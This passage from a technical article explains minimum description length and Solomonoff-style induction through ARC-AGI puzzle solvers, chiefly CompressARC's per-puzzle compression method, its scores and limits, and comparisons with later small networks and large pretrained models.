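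GPT-4 proposed rules in English, such as moving every object to the centre. Barber and colleagues multiplied each rule's simplicity by the share of cells it got right in the example grids to give the rule a score. Simplicity ran from 1 for the shortest description to about 0 for the longest. They predicted the colour of each cell in the new grid by a vote among the rules, weighted by score. For comparison, they combined the same rules using Bayes' rule with equal priors.

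| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Correct cells out of 25, Solomonoff-inspired | Correct cells out of 25, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift up and down | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| Columns shift up and down | 20 | 15 | 16 |

The overall difference is three cells out of 75, which is too small to favour either method. Barber and colleagues argue that their scores represent uncertainty better, because the scores produced less confident predictions when none of the rules was right. But the predictions were also less confident on the second puzzle, where all of them were correct.

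The scoring differs from Solomonoff's in ways that could produce this caution. Under the universal prior, ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1,024, whereas in this method the weight falls in proportion to the extra length. A rule that gets 88 per cent of the example cells right also scores almost as well as one that gets 90 per cent, although Bayes' rule could favour the second much more strongly. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal and that no scoring can select the correct rule if the language model never proposes it.

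### Data in training and data in the prompt

In Wan and Mei's experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters sorted text messages into spam and genuine messages with 90 per cent accuracy after seeing ten well-chosen examples. Ten yes-or-no labels contain at most 10 bits of information, far too few to specify what English words mean or what a scam looks like. The prompt also told the model that the task was to recognise spam. The labels could at most help the model choose among distinctions it had already learned.

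A large model may have been trained on trillions of tokens before it receives a prompt. If it was trained on one trillion, a 500-token prompt is one part in two billion of its data. Young and Witbrock suggest that a fair comparison might give Solomonoff's predictor the entire training text as the beginning of its sequence. M might then need only a few examples too. The earlier error bound would depend on the complexity of the task given the training text, which might be 30 bits for a task that would take millions of bits to specify from scratch.

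Chinchilla's compression of images is somewhat better evidence of learning from the prompt, because the model was trained mainly on text. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that the training data included some images or sounds encoded as text. Even if it didn't, the model had been trained on a vast number of sequences in which detecting repetition or gradual change improved prediction, and it may have applied what it learned from them to the images. To find out how much a system can learn from a few examples alone, we would have to test it without any earlier training.

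## Solving a puzzle from that puzzle alone

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) describe CompressARC, a neural network that starts with random parameters for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system acquires new skills from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in the smallest box around a red shape with light blue. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It has two guesses, and a guess counts only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are right. A 10 by 10 grid with ten colours allows 10^100 answers, so a random guess will almost certainly be wrong. The average person solves 76.2 per cent of the 400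 training puzzles. A further 400 evaluation puzzles are harder.

### Minimum description length

CompressARC applies the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. For data D, it chooses the model M with the smallest value of

L(M) + L(D given M)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to state the data given the model. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) had already applied this formula to ARC. The second term there includes the bits needed to correct every cell that the model gets wrong, so a very short rule that gets many cells wrong can lose to a longer rule that fits.

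If a model's prior weight is 2^-L(M) and L(D given M) is its log loss, then L(M) + L(D given M) is -log2 of the prior times the likelihood in Bayes' rule. MDL therefore picks the hypothesis with the most weight in the Bayesian mixture and ignores the others. In the first worked example, after six matching bits, "repeat 01" has a total of 6 bits and the coin has 7. MDL picks the pattern and predicts the next bit with certainty, whereas the mixture gives that bit a probability of 0.83. The two methods differ most when there is little data.

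Finding the shortest description among all programs is as impossible as computing K. MDL becomes usable when we restrict it to models whose description lengths a computer can calculate.

### From a short program to a trainable network

Liao and Gu start from an ideal they can't reach: the shortest program that prints all the puzzles, with any grids allowed in place of the missing ones. That program would probably print the correct grids, because it already needs the rule to print the known outputs with little code, and printing anything else would take extra instructions.

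To make the search feasible, they fix most of the program and leave blanks to fill in for each puzzle. The completed program generates an array of random numbers, the code z. A neural network, the decoder, turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one. The program then draws a colour for each cell, with corrections that give every known cell its correct colour.

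Each number in z initially follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Numbers like this cost nothing to state, because the program can generate them itself, but they contain no information about the puzzle. Training can shift a number's mean to μ and narrow its standard deviation to σ, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new curve and the old one:

(μ² + σ² - 1) / (2 ln 2) - log2(σ) bits

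With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, for example, the number takes 3.3 bits. This is the right length because a compressor could go through the program's random draws in order until it found one that looked as if it came from the new curve, then write down that draw's position in the list. If one draw in 2^k is suitable, the position takes about k bits. The search would take about 2^k attempts, so Liao and Gu skip it. CompressARC instead draws z directly from the new curves and adds the length that the position would have had, so it estimates the size of a compressed file without producing one.

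The corrections take as many bits as the network's log loss on the known cells. If the network gives the right colour a probability of 0.99 in each of 2,000 known cells, the corrections take 29 bits in total. The missing grid adds no bits, since any filling is allowed.

The loss is the sum of these two terms, but Liao and Gu give the second more weight, so the loss isn't exactly a length. Gradient descent lowers it by making 2,000 small adjustments to the means, the standard deviations and the network's parameters. At each step the network produces a version of the missing grid. CompressARC counts how often each version appears, giving almost no weight to those from the first 150 steps and less weight to uncertain ones, and submits the two with the highest totals.

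### Colouring the boxes

In one puzzle with two worked examples, light blue lines divide each input grid into nine boxes. In the output, the corner boxes are black and the center box is magenta. The top middle box is red, the bottom middle box is blue, the middle left box is yellow and the middle right box is green. The network's version of the missing grid developed as follows.

| Training steps | The network's answer |
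|---|---|
| 50 | Light blue lines in the right places, other cells unsettled |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells have similar colours |
| 200 | Larger patches of colour that stop at the lines |
| 350 | Side boxes mostly in the right colours, middle box still unclear |
| 1,500 | Correct, apart from an occasional error |

The code z consists of 18 arrays, each suited to one kind of fact, such as facts about each colour or about each row of each grid. Every array starts with room for about 14,000 bits, and minimising the loss reduces this amount. By the end, only four arrays still contained information. According to *arc agi without pretraining*, Liao and Gu's online account of the same work, one array identified which rows had light blue lines, and another did the same for columns. A third matched colours to directions, and the fourth distinguished magenta and light blue from the other colours. A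 person might describe the puzzle in much the same way.

For grids 20 cells wide and 20 high, we estimate that this description could be as short as about 55 bits, compared with about 5,600 for listing the colours of the 2,000 known cells one at a time. There are 190 ways to place two horizontal lines and 190 ways to place two vertical ones, so the lines take about 15 bits for each of the two worked pairs and for the test, or 45 bits in total. There are 720 ways to assign six colours to six roles, which adds 9.5 bits. The 55 bits don't include the rule itself, which is in the network's parameters.

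Liao and Gu say the run they show was lucky. In some repetitions, one of the four arrays lost all its information during training, and the network then usually failed to find the answer, so gradient descent can miss a short description that exists.

### Which rules it finds

CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle on a consumer graphics card. The table gives the percentage of puzzles it solved.

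| Training steps | Training set, 2 guesses | Evaluation set, 2 guesses | Evaluation set, 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 500 | 27.5 | 15 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.75 | 19.25 | 28.75 |
| 2,000 | 34.75 | 20 | 33.75 |

The final evaluation score is equivalent to solving 80 of 400 puzzles. For about 55 more, the right answer ranked in the top thousand but not in the top two.

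For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard network for processing images, on the worked pairs of one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, automatically failing those whose outputs differ in size from the inputs. An ordinary network can't learn much from so few grids. But the U-Net lacked both CompressARC's loss and its design, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference. Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, could have settled this, but the paper has none.

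CompressARC can fill gaps in a pattern, crop a grid, join dots with straight lines, detect adjacent cells and move shapes a short distance. It can't count, swap two colours, rotate or enlarge a shape, tell whether a region is connected, or repeat an operation many times. In one puzzle a pattern has to grow from the edge of the grid to its centre. The network continues it correctly for a few cells and gets the rest wrong.

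Swapping two colours or repeating a step takes only a few instructions in most programming languages. But CompressARC's network runs its layers only four times, so it has no equivalent of a loop. Which rules count as simple therefore depends on the decoder, just as it depended on the universal machine for Solomonoff's predictor, and CompressARC's decoder can't express some rules at all. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) tried a decoder that learns a local rule from a puzzle's own examples and applies it to the grid repeatedly.

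### What the designers supplied

The most important built-in knowledge is symmetry. Whatever its parameters, the network treats all orders of the pairs, all colours, and all rotations and reflections of the grids alike. Before z breaks the symmetry, all 720 recolourings of a puzzle are equally probable, so none can have a probability above 1/720. The 9.5 bits needed to specify which colour has which role must therefore come from z or from the corrections, and the loss counts them in either case.

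Whatever the network learns about red in one pair of grids also applies to blue in the next. It could hardly learn from two pairs alone that colours are interchangeable, because two pairs seldom show every colour in every role.

Liao and Gu also built in much else. The network treats black as the background and never uses a colour that is absent from the puzzle. A separate piece of code predicts the size of the output where it can. One layer shifts a grid by a single cell, and another carries the largest value seen so far along a row, column or diagonal, which helps to draw lines. Liao and Gu say they designed particular layers to supply particular abilities, and believe that the layers do so. Although the network learned from only one puzzle, Liao and Gu used the 400 training puzzles to improve its design.

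MDL permits this as long as the bits are counted. The program has to specify the network's design only once for all the puzzles, so an 80,000-bit design would add an average of 200 bits per puzzle across 400 puzzles. But the loss includes neither the design nor the parameters. Even at one bit each, the parameters would take more than ten times as many bits as a plain list of the cells in the boxes puzzle.

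Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless", because it lets the network memorise information without adding to the description length being minimised. This seems to have happened in the puzzle with a box around a red shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000, an array in z lost most of its information, yet the answer stayed the same. They believe the array had marked the light blue cells and that the parameters then stored this information instead. CompressARC's results are therefore good evidence that minimising a partial description length is useful, but weaker evidence about minimising the total.

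It is hard to say how much of the score comes from the symmetries. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of colour symmetry in a larger system that learns from many puzzles. With other settings matched, building in the symmetry raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 32.3 to 45.3 per cent. But the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the network that system was based on, scored 44.6 per cent with its original settings and no built-in colour symmetry. Hand-written knowledge can also do well without any learning. Liao and Gu cite a brute-force search through rules that solved 40 per cent of a different, private set of puzzles.

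### Later networks trained from scratch

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by a researcher who writes as mvakde, describes a small transformer with none of CompressARC's special layers. It also solves 20 per cent of the puzzles when trained on one at a time. It trains on recoloured and rotated copies of the grids, so the symmetries come from the data. The special layers may therefore matter less than the symmetries, but the evidence is a single figure in a blog post.

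When the transformer trains on all the puzzles together, without seeing the hidden answers, its score rises to 44 per cent, and the computing costs 67 cents. Each puzzle has its own short list of learned numbers, which lets the shared network apply a different rule to each. Removing these lists lowers the score to 24 per cent, and so does treating the grids as one long line of cells. A network that trains on hundreds of puzzles at once is no longer learning from a single puzzle. Some critics objected that test puzzles should come one at a time, and mvakde partly agrees.

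mvakde's original idea was closer to MDL. *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* argues that solvers fail because they leave some of the available data uncompressed, and the first version of the transformer accordingly learned to predict the input grids too. The later version predicts only the outputs and does at least as well, which counts against the argument.

Other small networks vary in how much they gain from additional puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, examined one called HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that most of its score came from training on the evaluation puzzles' own examples. HRM scored 31 per cent with only those examples and about 40 per cent when it also had the training puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) reports that without earlier training on other puzzles,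 TRM does much worse, while VARC, which treats the grids as images, remains competitive.

Once a network has learned from related puzzles, a new rule may need only a short description. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) took a trained VARC network and adjusted only the numbers that identify the puzzle, which are less than 0.01 per cent of the network's parameters. The network solved more than 13 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles on the first guess, but it could fail on simple rules unlike those in its training.

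More examples of the same rule can help a lot. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) trained VARC from scratch on a new set of puzzles with ten test grids each. VARC got all ten right on 2 per cent of the puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle, and on 58.3 per cent when it had 24. The extra examples probably ruled out wrong rules that a better prior would have given little weight from the start.

Three examples can mislead people as well. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represented the rules behind people's answers as programs, and found that these rules are often simpler than the intended one. In one puzzle, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections fits some scattered coloured cells. A program that always uses the same one is fourteen lines shorter. If it gets cells wrong in any of the examples, MDL adds the length of the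 corrections, which may exceed the length saved. If it fits all the examples, MDL ranks it above the longer program, but its answer may still differ from the official one.

Large pretrained models score far higher than CompressARC. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent in 2024, at more than $200 a puzzle, and mvakde regards both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, as saturated by language models. CompressARC solves about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. The gap shows that earlier training helps a lot with these puzzles, but how much of that training was general is unclear, because the answers to the public puzzles are online and developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

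It also doesn't show that the puzzles CompressARC fails contain too little information. People solve most ARC puzzles from the same few grids, though they also draw on a lifetime of other experience. Some failures must come from the decoder, which can't count or loop. Others come from the search. In the boxes puzzle, the failed runs had the same grids and decoder as the successful one.
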